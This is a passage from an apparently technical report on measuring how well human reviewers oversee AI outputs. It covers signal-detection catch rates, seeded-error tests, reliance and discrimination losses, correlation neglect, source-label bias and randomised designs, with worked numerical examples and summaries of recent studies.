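| 1.35 (the best) | 30% | 1.5% | 30 | 14 | +16 |
| 1.73 | 18% | 0.5% | 18 | 5 | +13 |

An organisation that pushed her to catch more errors could easily make its decisions worse. At a criterion of 0.50 she would catch 62% of them but spoil even more correct outputs. Accuracy is 91.3% in both the second and last rows, although she catches more than twice as many errors in one as in the other. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises studies that report only accuracy and agreement with the AI, because readers can't tell from either figure whether a system's design has moved people's thresholds.

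### The best criterion

The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake matters. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formula for it. If a is the AI's accuracy, B is the benefit of fixing an error and C is the harm from spoiling a correct output, it becomes

best criterion = ln[ (a / (1 − a)) × (C / B) ] / d′

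With a 90% accurate AI and equally serious mistakes, this is ln 9 / 1.63, or about 1.35. The reviewer therefore objects slightly too readily, but correcting that would gain only about 3 cases per 1,000. Improving her skill would help much more. If she raised her d′ from 1.63 to 2 and used the best criterion for it, the net gain would be about 30 cases per 1,000.

If the AI is right 98% of the time, the best criterion for her present skill is ln 49 / 1.63, or about 2.39. She would then reject only about two outputs in 1,000, and the net gain would be at most about half a case. To fix a substantial share of the 20 errors without spoiling as many correct outputs, she would need to be far better at recognising errors. With a d′ of 3, the net gain would be about 9 cases.

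These figures assume that all mistakes are equally serious. If missing one of the 98%-accurate AI's errors were ten times as bad as rejecting a correct output, the best criterion would fall to about 0.98. The reviewer would then catch 44% of the errors and reject 3.7% of the correct outputs, which is close to what she does now. An evaluator therefore can't call a reviewer too suspicious or too trusting without deciding how much each kind of mistake matters.

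### Where the model is too simple

The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves with the same spread. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a study of vision, notes that simple versions of the theory make this assumption. It may fit AI errors badly. Suppose 40 of the 100 errors are glaring and the other 60 look exactly like correct outputs. The reviewer could then catch the 40 without rejecting anything else, and if she lowered her threshold, most of the additional rejections would be false. Evaluators can check the assumption by asking reviewers how sure they are that each output is wrong, then calculating the catch and false rejection rates at several levels of certainty.

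A reviewer may also have more than one threshold, as the rational operator does in Douer and Meyer's model. For example, a doctor may overrule an AI's "no disease" more readily than its "disease". An average of the two thresholds doesn't show which kind of AI error the doctor is more likely to miss.

Shi and colleagues found a large difference of this kind when they compared people's judgements with those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On one set of household-robot tasks, groups of three people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have allowed, and Sonnet refused only 2 that the people would have allowed. Among the safe tasks, Sonnet allowed 15 that the people refused, and the people allowed only 1 that Sonnet refused. Adding these people would have made the robot safer but less useful, and a single catch rate would show neither effect clearly.

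A team's average catch rate can also be misleading, since a 40% average might combine people who catch 70% of errors with people who catch 10%. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports that nearly 4,000 people who took a standard face-recognition test varied widely in ability. David Dobolyi, who led the study, argues that organisations using people to check facial-recognition matches need to measure how well each person does it.

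Langer and colleagues extend the model to unfair outputs, but the evaluator must first choose a standard of fairness. Many kinds of unfairness can't be detected from a single case. A reviewer who reads one woman's application can't tell whether the AI refuses women more often than equally qualified men, so a low catch rate may only mean that the reviewer needed to see many decisions together.

### Running a seeded-error test

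To calculate a catch rate, the evaluator has to know which outputs were wrong, but records of ordinary work don't include errors that nobody noticed. One solution is to place known errors among the AI's outputs and see whether reviewers find them.

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with planted threats. During a normal shift, software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a message after the screener responds, revealing that the image was a test. Real bombs are so rare that an airport would otherwise have almost no data on how often its staff miss them. An organisation overseeing an AI can copy the procedure if the system withdraws every planted error, caught or not, before it affects anyone.

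**Choosing the errors.** The simplest way to create test errors is to alter correct AI outputs, but these errors are probably too easy to catch, because AIs tend to make mistakes on cases that people also find hard. In Shi and colleagues' data, people working without help were right on about 76% of the questions that Sonnet answered correctly, but only 37% of those it got wrong. An error planted by reversing a correct answer is therefore usually on one of the easier questions. Those people were answering questions rather than reviewing outputs, but planted errors are likely to be too easy for reviewers as well.

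Genuine errors from the AI's past work are more realistic than invented ones, but they are an imperfect sample because the organisation knows only about errors that somebody found, perhaps after an appeal or a complaint. If it has to invent errors, it can imitate the kinds the AI makes. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, plant unsupported additions and omissions in AI-written drafts because published studies found both to be common in machine-written summaries. They insert the errors with a separate program. When they told the AI to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, it refused all five times, and its explanation sometimes revealed the planned error.

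The test also needs correct outputs that look suspicious, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. Peh and colleagues therefore include true but surprising statements alongside the errors and record whether candidates wrongly reject them.

**Choosing how often errors appear.** A test with many errors is quicker but can change how reviewers behave. Suppose a perfectly rational reviewer has a d′ of 1.63, considers all mistakes equally serious and knows how common errors are.

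| Share of outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 21% |
| 10% | 30% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 6% | 0.07% |

Her skill is the same in every row, but she misses a larger share of errors when they are rare because a suspicious-looking output is then more likely to be correct. Her catch rate on a test in which half the outputs were wrong would therefore be much higher than in ordinary work.

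Boredom can widen the gap. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) cites human-factors research in which people become complacent and less vigilant when a system is highly reliable. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct outputs in a row may stop looking carefully, which reduces both her skill and her readiness to object.

The safest approach is to plant errors so rarely that the overall error rate hardly changes, but this takes time. At 5 planted errors per 1,000 outputs, planting 100 would take 20,000 outputs. A quicker option is to measure d′ in a test with many errors, then estimate the false rejection rate in ordinary work by rechecking only the outputs that the reviewer rejected. In the running example, that means rechecking 67 outputs and finding that 27 were correct, a false rejection rate of roughly 3%. With a d′ of 1.63, the formula gives a catch rate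 of about 40%. This estimate will be too high if she pays more attention during the test than on a normal day.

Planting more errors lets an evaluator estimate a reviewer's catch rate more precisely. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. With 100 errors, the margin is about 10 points. An evaluator would need about 390 errors under the old procedure and 390 under a new one to reliably detect a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 50%. Many organisations will therefore get useful figures for a team long before they get them for individual reviewers.

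Perfect scores are a problem in short tests because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction, which adds half a case to each count and one to each total. With this correction, a reviewer who catches all 10 errors and accepts all 90 correct outputs has a d′ of about 4.2. The same perfect scores on a test twice as long would give about 4.8. Neither figure is precise, because the difference comes entirely from the length of the test.

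Comparisons between groups also require identical scoring. Shi and colleagues used the majority answer of three people for each question, but on one dataset they had initially included data from an earlier collection, which gave the unassisted group about seven answers per question. A majority of seven is usually more accurate than a majority of three, and the extra answers reversed the apparent effect of AI assistance. On another dataset, their software had discarded 26% of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none from one assisted group. They corrected both mistakes before calculating their results.

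Reviewers can know that the organisation sometimes plants errors, but they shouldn't know when or where. According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, such warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. Announcing that a test starts on Monday may therefore improve oversight only until the test ends. Planted errors also shouldn't have an unusual font, a different writing style or a delay before they appear.

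If reviewers can use another AI during the test, it may do the checking for them. When Peh and colleagues gave an AI a flawed draft and its source, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. An organisation whose reviewers use such tools at work should allow them in the test, but the catch rate then measures the reviewer and the tool together. Peh and colleagues have so far tried their scoring only on simulated candidates, so it is unknown whether it reflects real people's ability to check an AI's work.

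### When a medical AI stops working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) used planted errors to test whether medical professionals would notice an AI malfunctioning. The 48 participants (30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students) listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI, which the researchers had described as 96% accurate.

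The researchers edited the AI's advice so that it was right for 9 of the first 10 recordings, 6 of the second 10, 5 of the third 10 and none of the last 10. For the last 10, they also paired each recording with a picture of a different one, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the advice before classifying each recording. The others classified it themselves first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice.

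In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI. Since only one of the AI's ten answers was wrong, participants must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how many of them caught the error. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI, but worse than people judging without its advice. By the last block, where all the advice was wrong, their accuracy had fallen to 58%, which was therefore also their catch rate.

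Few participants noticed that the AI had deteriorated. Only 6 of the 48 reported it without prompting, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Participants' average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Their deference may have been rational. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, she should conclude that the AI is about 86% likely to be right. Repeated disagreement should eventually make her doubt the 96%, but participants never learned the right answers, and their confidence in their own diagnoses also fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led them to question themselves instead of the AI. Hospital staff would be in a similar position if an AI with good published results became inaccurate.

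The experiment may not predict catch rates in hospitals well. Participants heard isolated recordings without examining a patient, and real malfunctions may be subtler or come and go. Everyone also completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. The researchers chose recordings of similar difficulty for each block, whereas a real AI may fail mainly on the difficult ones.

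### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Schlicker and colleagues expected participants to catch more errors if they classified each sound before seeing the advice, because they would have their own opinion to compare with it. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but in the last block, participants who classified first caught 52% of the errors, while those who saw the advice first caught 65%.

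This is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks, but the 13-point gap in the last block has a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points, calculated from the published averages and spreads. The last block also can't separate skill from readiness to reject, because it contained no correct advice and someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

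The results show that people who form their own opinion first can still be misled by the AI's advice. The accuracy of participants' initial judgements did not change significantly across the blocks, but many replaced a right answer with a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice. In the diagnostic trial with 70 clinicians, those who gave their assessment first also did no better than those who saw the AI's opinion first (82% against 85%).

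Initial judgements are still worth recording for measurement. An organisation could collect them for only a sample of cases to avoid slowing down every review.

### When AI assistance reduces catches

People increasingly use one AI to help them check the work of another. If both AIs make the same mistakes, reviewers may accept errors they would otherwise have caught. In Shi and colleagues' study of 416 people, those who saw an AI's suggestions were about as accurate overall as those who didn't, but they were right less often on the questions the AI got wrong (20.6% versus 36.7%).

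"The AI" here means Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering the questions alone. Sonnet also produced the three suggestions that people saw, but in a separate run, so the suggestions could differ from its answers. For some factual questions, it could search the web when answering alone but not when making suggestions. The gap between the groups therefore doesn't measure how often people accepted a wrong suggestion.

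Another group worked with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which divided each question into smaller ones and filled in many of the answers. Their overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the questions that Gemini alone got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Signal detection gives a rough idea of what changed. In the table, a catch is a right answer to a question the AI got wrong, and a false rejection is a wrong answer to a question the AI got right. The d′ and criterion are calculated from the published rates.

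| Group | Right when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 23.7% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| With Sonnet's suggestions | 20.6% | 16.4% | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Unassisted, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 22.4% | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 21.8% | 10.9% | 0.45 | 1.01 |

People disagreed with the AI less often with both kinds of assistance. Those who worked with Gemini were about as good as before at telling when it was wrong, so they caught fewer errors because their criterion for disagreeing was higher. Those who saw Sonnet's suggestions also became worse at telling when Sonnet was wrong. The figures are approximate because they combine eight very different datasets. Some questions also had more than two possible answers, so a person could disagree with a wrong AI and still be wrong.

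The same shift could be dangerous when people approve an AI agent's plans. When people reviewed detailed plans for household robots without AI help, they identified 89.7% of the unsafe ones. This fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's, while people became better at recognising safe plans. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy could miss that its reviewers were approving more unsafe plans.

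Offering several answers did not solve the problem. People saw Sonnet's three suggestions in random order, without its confidence in each. When Sonnet's highest-confidence suggestion was wrong but another was right, only 11% of people who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one in a dataset about deception, and 16% did in a dataset about conversations.

In one deception question, a chatbot told a user that "my demographic trend" made eating disorders statistically less likely, which implied that the user was male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. Three unassisted people all recognised the contradiction and called the answer deceptive, in line with the dataset's label. Two of three people who saw Sonnet's suggestions called the answer honest, although one of the suggestions pointed out the problem.

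Shi and colleagues did not show that they assigned people to the groups at random, so differences between the people could explain part of these results. They suggest testing assistance that shows evidence without the AI's verdict. This kind of assistance led to more appropriate reliance in an earlier fact-checking study. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* similarly found that people using "hypothesis-driven" systems, which help them weigh possible answers instead of recommending one, had thresholds close to those of people without AI.

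## Finding why a human and an AI together fall short

The reviewer in the running example at first disagreed with 70 of the AI's 100 wrong outputs and 40 of its 900 right ones, but she overrode only 40 of the wrong outputs and 27 of the right ones. She therefore made 17 fewer correct decisions than she could have made by ignoring the AI. To recover them, her organisation needs to know whether she defers to the AI too often or on the wrong cases, because the remedies are different.

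### The usual measures of reliance

Most researchers describe the goal as "appropriate reliance", which means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it. Ten of them looked only at whether the final decision followed right or wrong advice. Another ten also considered what people had thought before seeing the advice, using two ratios:

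relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose the reviewer overrode only outputs she had initially disagreed with. She switched to the AI's answer in 13 of the 40 cases where she was initially wrong and the AI was right, so her relative AI reliance is 33%. She kept her own answer in 40 of the 70 cases where she was initially right and the AI was wrong, so her relative self-reliance is 57%. Both ratios leave out the 890 cases in which she and the AI initially agreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from such cases.

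The remaining two experiments classified every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed.

Even the basic terms have more than one meaning. If over-reliance covers every wrong output the reviewer accepted, her rate is 60 out of 100. But Raees and Papangelis list a formula that counts only the right answers a person gave up, as a share of all initial disagreements, which makes her rate 30 out of 110, or 27%. Comparing over-reliance rates from two experiments therefore requires checking the formulas first.

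Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on which measures to use. Of the 22 experiments, 20 recruited lay people, mostly online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Changes to the task or the display reportedly improved appropriate reliance in seven experiments, made it worse in five, and had no clear effect in six.

### The problem of hindsight

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases where a doctor disagrees with it, and nothing about a case shows whether it is one of the 10 exceptions. She should follow the AI every time. The usual definition still counts the 10 exceptions as over-reliance and gives her a relative self-reliance of zero. If she kept her own answer in 10 randomly chosen cases, her relative self-reliance would rise to about 10%, but her correct decisions would fall from 90 to about 82.

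*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the usual way of judging reliance "outcome-graded", because it depends on how each case turned out. The paper contrasts this with "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether following the AI was the better bet at the time. People don't know the outcome when they decide, so they can only be expected to make good bets.

Guo and colleagues point out that outcome grading also leads to contradictory diagnoses. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they would have done better by following the AI more. Yet researchers who applied the usual definition to such results often concluded that people's main fault was accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should follow the AI less. The definition also treats all mistakes alike, so following wrong advice when the case was nearly a toss-up counts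 the same as following it when the person had clear reason to reject it.

A rising score can be just as misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI that drew on several kinds of data gave people advice that was right in 75% of trials. Appropriate reliance was 61.8% when people saw only the overall advice, and 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice based on each kind of data. The score was higher because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right, not because they had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Someone who accepted every piece of advice would have scored 75%.

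### Baseline and benchmark

Guo and colleagues' framework compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often the human and the AI are right in each kind of case, but not the answer to the case at hand. This decision-maker can only choose between the human's answer J and the AI's answer A, unlike the similar one used in the measures of information value.

The framework starts with the reliance level, which is how often the final decision D matches the AI's answer when the human's own answer was different:

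reliance level = P(D = A | A ≠ J)

For a reviewer who makes yes-or-no decisions, this is the same as the switch fraction. The framework sets two standards for the result. The baseline is the average payoff of the human or the AI alone, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between their answers case by case. The difference between them is the most that anyone could gain by combining these answers.

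In the running example, suppose the AI often misreads handwriting. Of the 110 cases where the reviewer and the AI disagreed at first, 80 were handwritten forms, and the reviewer was right on 64 of them. The other 30 were typed forms, and the AI was right on 24. The ideal decision-maker keeps the reviewer's answer for every handwritten form and takes the AI's answer for every typed one, which gives 64 + 24 = 88 correct decisions. Another 860 correct decisions come from cases where the reviewer and the AI agreed on the right answer.

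| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 900 |
| Reviewer alone (the baseline) | 930 |
| Reviewer with AI | 913 |
| Ideal decision-maker who follows the AI as often as the reviewer does | 940.2 |
| Ideal decision-maker (the benchmark) | 948 |

The reviewer makes a positive net contribution to the AI's results, but she falls below the baseline and 35 decisions short of the benchmark.

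### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

To explain the shortfall, Guo and colleagues add an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but can choose the cases. The reviewer followed the AI in 43 of the 110 disagreements, a reliance level of 39%, while the ideal level is 30 out of 110, or 27%. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 43 times would do so on all 30 typed forms and then on 13 handwritten ones. On a handwritten form, the AI has a 20% chance of being right and the reviewer an 80% chance, so following the AI loses an average of 0.6 correct decisions per form. Over 13 forms the loss is 7.8, which lowers the average number of correct decisions from 948 to 940.2.

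These 7.8 decisions are the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The other 27.2, from 940.2 down to 913, are the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the most that anyone could gain:

reliance loss = (benchmark − ideal result at the person's reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (ideal result at the person's reliance level − actual result) / (benchmark − baseline)

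The denominator here is 948 − 930 = 18, so the reliance loss is 0.43 and the discrimination loss is 1.51. They add up to more than 1 because the reviewer did worse than the baseline.

Her main problem is therefore her choice of when to defer to the AI. She had been right in 30 of the 43 cases where she deferred. If she had deferred in 43 randomly chosen disagreements instead, she would have ended with about 918 correct decisions rather than 913.

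Changing how often she follows the AI could gain more than 7.8 decisions. That figure assumes an ideal choice of cases, but she chooses so badly that never giving way to the AI would gain 17. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

Both losses are in units of payoff because the distance from the ideal reliance level can be misleading. If the human and the AI were equally uninformative, reliance levels of 10% and 90% would produce the same payoff, and neither would reduce it.

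Real cases rarely fall into two neat groups, so the benchmark is the hardest part to estimate. If every case is unique, an evaluator who calculates the best choice from the recorded results will assume that the ideal decision-maker knew each answer in advance. Guo and colleagues treat the resulting benchmark as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and find the best choice for each group. They use separate data to check that the groups are not too small, since very small groups would also fit the recorded answers too closely.

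The framework doesn't suit numerical estimates, because people often settle on a figure between their own and the AI's. It also assumes that an ideal decision-maker can't correct the 30 cases in which the reviewer and the AI made the same mistake, although a real reviewer might notice such a mistake on a second look.

### Three older experiments

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three experiments published between 2019 and 2021. The AIs in those experiments are long out of date, but the results show how the method can change the explanation of why a human and an AI together fall short.

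In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with different kinds of help from an AI. They did better when the AI gave them more information. But the AI was much more accurate than they were, and in every condition the AI alone did better than people with the AI. The benchmark, which is the performance of an ideal decision-maker who uses both the AI's output and people's judgements, was only slightly higher than the AI's performance. No display could therefore have made people with the AI much more accurate than the AI alone.

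The reanalysis also compared showing people the AI's overall accuracy with showing them a heatmap of the words that influenced it. Reliance loss was similar, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy figure. Guo and colleagues suggest that the figure helped people see when the AI was more likely than they were to be right. This is a little puzzling, since the figure is the same for every hotel review.

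Bansal and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from an American law-school admissions test and made the AI about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI did better than either alone in every condition. Adding explanations did not help further, and the researchers suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. According to the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so teaching these participants to be more sceptical in general would not have addressed the main problem.

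Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's estimate together with the defendant's profile, while others made their own prediction before seeing the estimate and could then revise it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought their overall use of the AI closer to the ideal without helping them tell when it was wrong. This comparison is less secure than the others, because people who saw the AI's estimate from the start never recorded their own judgement, which the framework requires.

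### Counting the same evidence twice

A high discrimination loss shows that people follow the AI on the wrong cases, but it does not identify the fault in their reasoning. One possible fault is correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a blood test raises it to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The doctor and the AI have both read the test, so the AI's report of 75% adds no information. But a doctor who takes the report as independent confirmation will multiply the odds and arrive at 9 to 1, or 90%. This can change her decision. If her physical examination points against the disease by 4 to 1, the correct odds are 3 to 4, or 43%. Counting the blood test twice makes them 9 to 4, or 69%, and she treats a patient who probably doesn't have the disease.

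Amin and colleagues work out when this error outweighs the benefit of the AI's new information. Their model concerns numerical estimates and measures loss by the average squared error. It describes the quality of each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the human's information, τ_A for the AI's, and λ for the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the human already has. A person who ignores the overlap has an expected loss of

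1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the loss if the two sources really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap.

If less than half of the AI's information is already known to the person, seeing its advice always helps her. With more overlap, the advice makes her worse unless the AI's precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). There is also a higher cutoff,

λ = 1/2 + τ_H / [2(τ₀ + τ_H)]

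above which the person with the AI never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The table shows who does best when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, which puts the higher cutoff at 75%.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | AI's precision below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.67 | Between 0.67 and 1.11 | Above 1.11 |
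| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

Amin and colleagues call these three regimes impairment, complementarity and automation. In their model, a perfectly rational person using the AI would never do worse than the person or the AI alone, so impairment and automation both result from the double-counting. They also argue that a more capable AI will not necessarily overlap less with human knowledge. If it learns more from the same pool of sources, the share of its knowledge that people already have stays roughly constant.

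In a follow-up on yes-or-no decisions, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe people by two numbers. One is how far they allow for the overlap. The other is trust, the weight they put on the AI's information compared with the weight a rational person would give it. For someone who ignores the overlap entirely, a better AI can reduce accuracy when

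λ > 1 − trust/2

A person who already knows everything the AI knows counts the same information twice when she uses its advice. If she is right 76.0% of the time alone and trusts the AI fully, then by Kong and colleagues' accuracy formula, advice from an AI that is right 59% of the time would lower her accuracy to 75.2%. Advice from an AI that is right 66% of the time would lower it to 74.8%, the largest drop possible for someone this accurate who gives the AI full trust and no more. Double-counting alone therefore can't explain large losses in yes-or-no decisions, though it does more damage when people also trust the AI too much.

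Too little trust in the AI can offset the double-counting, because a person who discounts the AI's advice also discounts the evidence they share with it. But they also underuse any new information in the advice. The level of trust that leads to the most accurate decisions therefore depends on how much the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's and on how good the AI is.

Kong and colleagues estimated both numbers from ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two models released in 2024, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Access to an AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave its information only about a quarter of the rational weight. GPT-4o alone would have done better than people using it, while Llama alone would have done about as well as people using it. In a simulation, correcting people's trust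 in the AI raised accuracy by about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with Llama. The researchers could learn little from the data about whether people allowed for overlap, because there was not much of it.

Kong and colleagues link trust to reliance loss and awareness of overlap to discrimination loss, but the match is loose. Someone can follow an AI on the wrong cases without counting the same information twice, like the reviewer who doesn't realise that the AI misreads handwriting.

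### When only the label differs

People may also treat the same advice differently depending on where they think it came from. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved. Half the teachers, chosen at random, read that the suggestion came from a colleague, and the rest read that it came from an AI grading system.

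The suggested mark was always wrong. A list showed whether each of the student's five answers was correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark. Some teachers saw a student with four correct answers who deserved 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw a student with one correct answer who deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the fair one.

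| Suggested mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The estimated effects adjust for differences between teachers, such as age, subject and region. When the mark was harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. The difference between the unadjusted averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the mark was lenient, the label had no statistically significant effect, but the confidence interval is too wide to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

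Since the student's work and the suggested mark were the same, the label must have caused the difference for harsh marks. But the label accounted for only a small part of the gap between the teachers' marks and the fair one. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 3 points if they had accepted the suggestion outright. Some of that gap may reflect disagreement about what the work deserved. The experiment can't show how much, because it had no group that marked the exercise without a suggestion.

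Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more competent. This explanation is weak because they asked about competence only after teachers had entered their marks, and because teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both the harsh and the lenient cases. The effect appeared larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the researchers advise caution because some of the groups' estimates overlap.

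The design isolates a bias in how much weight people give the AI. It can't measure how well they tell right suggestions from wrong ones, because every suggestion was wrong and a teacher who distrusted them all would have done best.

### Matching the remedy to the loss

If the benchmark is barely above the baseline, as with the hotel reviews, neither training nor a better display will help much. The organisation can let either the human or the AI decide alone, whichever performs better, or give reviewers information that the AI lacks.

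When reliance loss is high, Guo and colleagues suggest telling people how accurate the AI has been on past cases. To decide whether to defer to the AI, the reviewer in the running example needs to know how often it is right when she disagrees with it, which is only 36% of the time. If she were told instead that it is right 90% of the time overall, she might defer to it even more.

When discrimination loss is high, people need help with individual cases. In the running example, separate figures for typed and handwritten forms would be enough. Where there is no simple pattern like this, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only if it lets people check the answer. If an AI reports that a maze has a way out and highlights the path, anyone can trace it in seconds. A list of the factors that influenced a prediction about re-arrest doesn't allow this kind of check. In their summary of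 29 experimental tasks, people and AI achieved complementarity in all five tasks where the explanations let people verify the answer. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well without the explanations. Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations counted as verifiable, so the pattern may be weaker than it looks. Many decisions also have no answer that a reviewer can check quickly.

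Sometimes reviewers have the evidence but don't examine it. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which includes making people think before they see the AI's answer, among the methods that have improved reliance. But in the re-arrest experiment, predicting first reduced only the reliance loss, which suggests some caution.

If reviewers count shared evidence twice, the display should show which of the AI's evidence came from the reviewer's own file and which is new. Encouraging these reviewers to trust the AI more without reducing the overlap could make their decisions worse. Amin and colleagues also propose training AIs to predict what people miss. Under Kong and colleagues' model, this could improve joint decisions even if the AI became no more accurate by itself.

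To reduce bias caused by the label, Goulas and colleagues recommend training teachers to spot an AI's typical errors, which seems sensible. They also recommend designing AI tools to signal competence, but this is hard to reconcile with their own finding that teachers who saw the AI as competent left more of its harsh marks in place. Hiding the source would remove the effect of the label, but teachers would still correct a colleague's mistakes only partly. An organisation can test its own reviewers for this bias by repeating the experiment on practice cases, with the same recommendations and randomly assigned labels.

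## Measuring the effect in real use

Outside experiments, the decision in a case often determines whether anyone learns the right answer. This is called the selective labels problem. For example, if a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court finds out whether the defendant returned for the hearing and whether they were arrested again, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

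The problem makes one kind of override harder to evaluate than the other. When an AI recommends detention and the judge releases the person, the court eventually learns whether the override was right. When the AI recommends release and the judge detains the person, the court can't tell from the record whether she caught an error or locked up someone harmless. A court that scored only the overrides with known outcomes would therefore leave out her decisions to detain people the AI recommended releasing.

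### Randomising who sees the AI's advice

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. A computer calculates the AI's recommendation for every case, but the judge sees it in only a random half. The judge still makes every decision, so a court can use this design even where the law requires a human to decide.

Suppose each half contains 1,000 defendants, and the AI's recommendation is based on a risk score.

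| | Judge sees the score | Judge doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no incident | 600 | 620 |
| Released, then an incident | 150 | 160 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 250 | 220 |

The second row shows that the score prevents 10 wrongful releases. Needless detentions can't be counted directly, because the third row doesn't separate them from the other detentions. But defendants were randomly assigned to the two halves, so each half should contain about the same number, N, of people who would cause no incident if released. With the score, judges released 600 of these people and needlessly detained the other N − 600. Without it, they needlessly detained N − 620. The score therefore adds 20 needless detentions, whatever N is.

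N must be at least 620, because judges released that many harmless people in one half, and at most 840, because 160 people in the same half caused an incident. Within those limits, the error rates vary a great deal, but the difference between them does not.

| Harmless people in each half (N) | Errors with the score | Errors without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 170 | 160 | 10 |
| 700 | 250 | 240 | 10 |
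| 840 | 390 | 380 | 10 |

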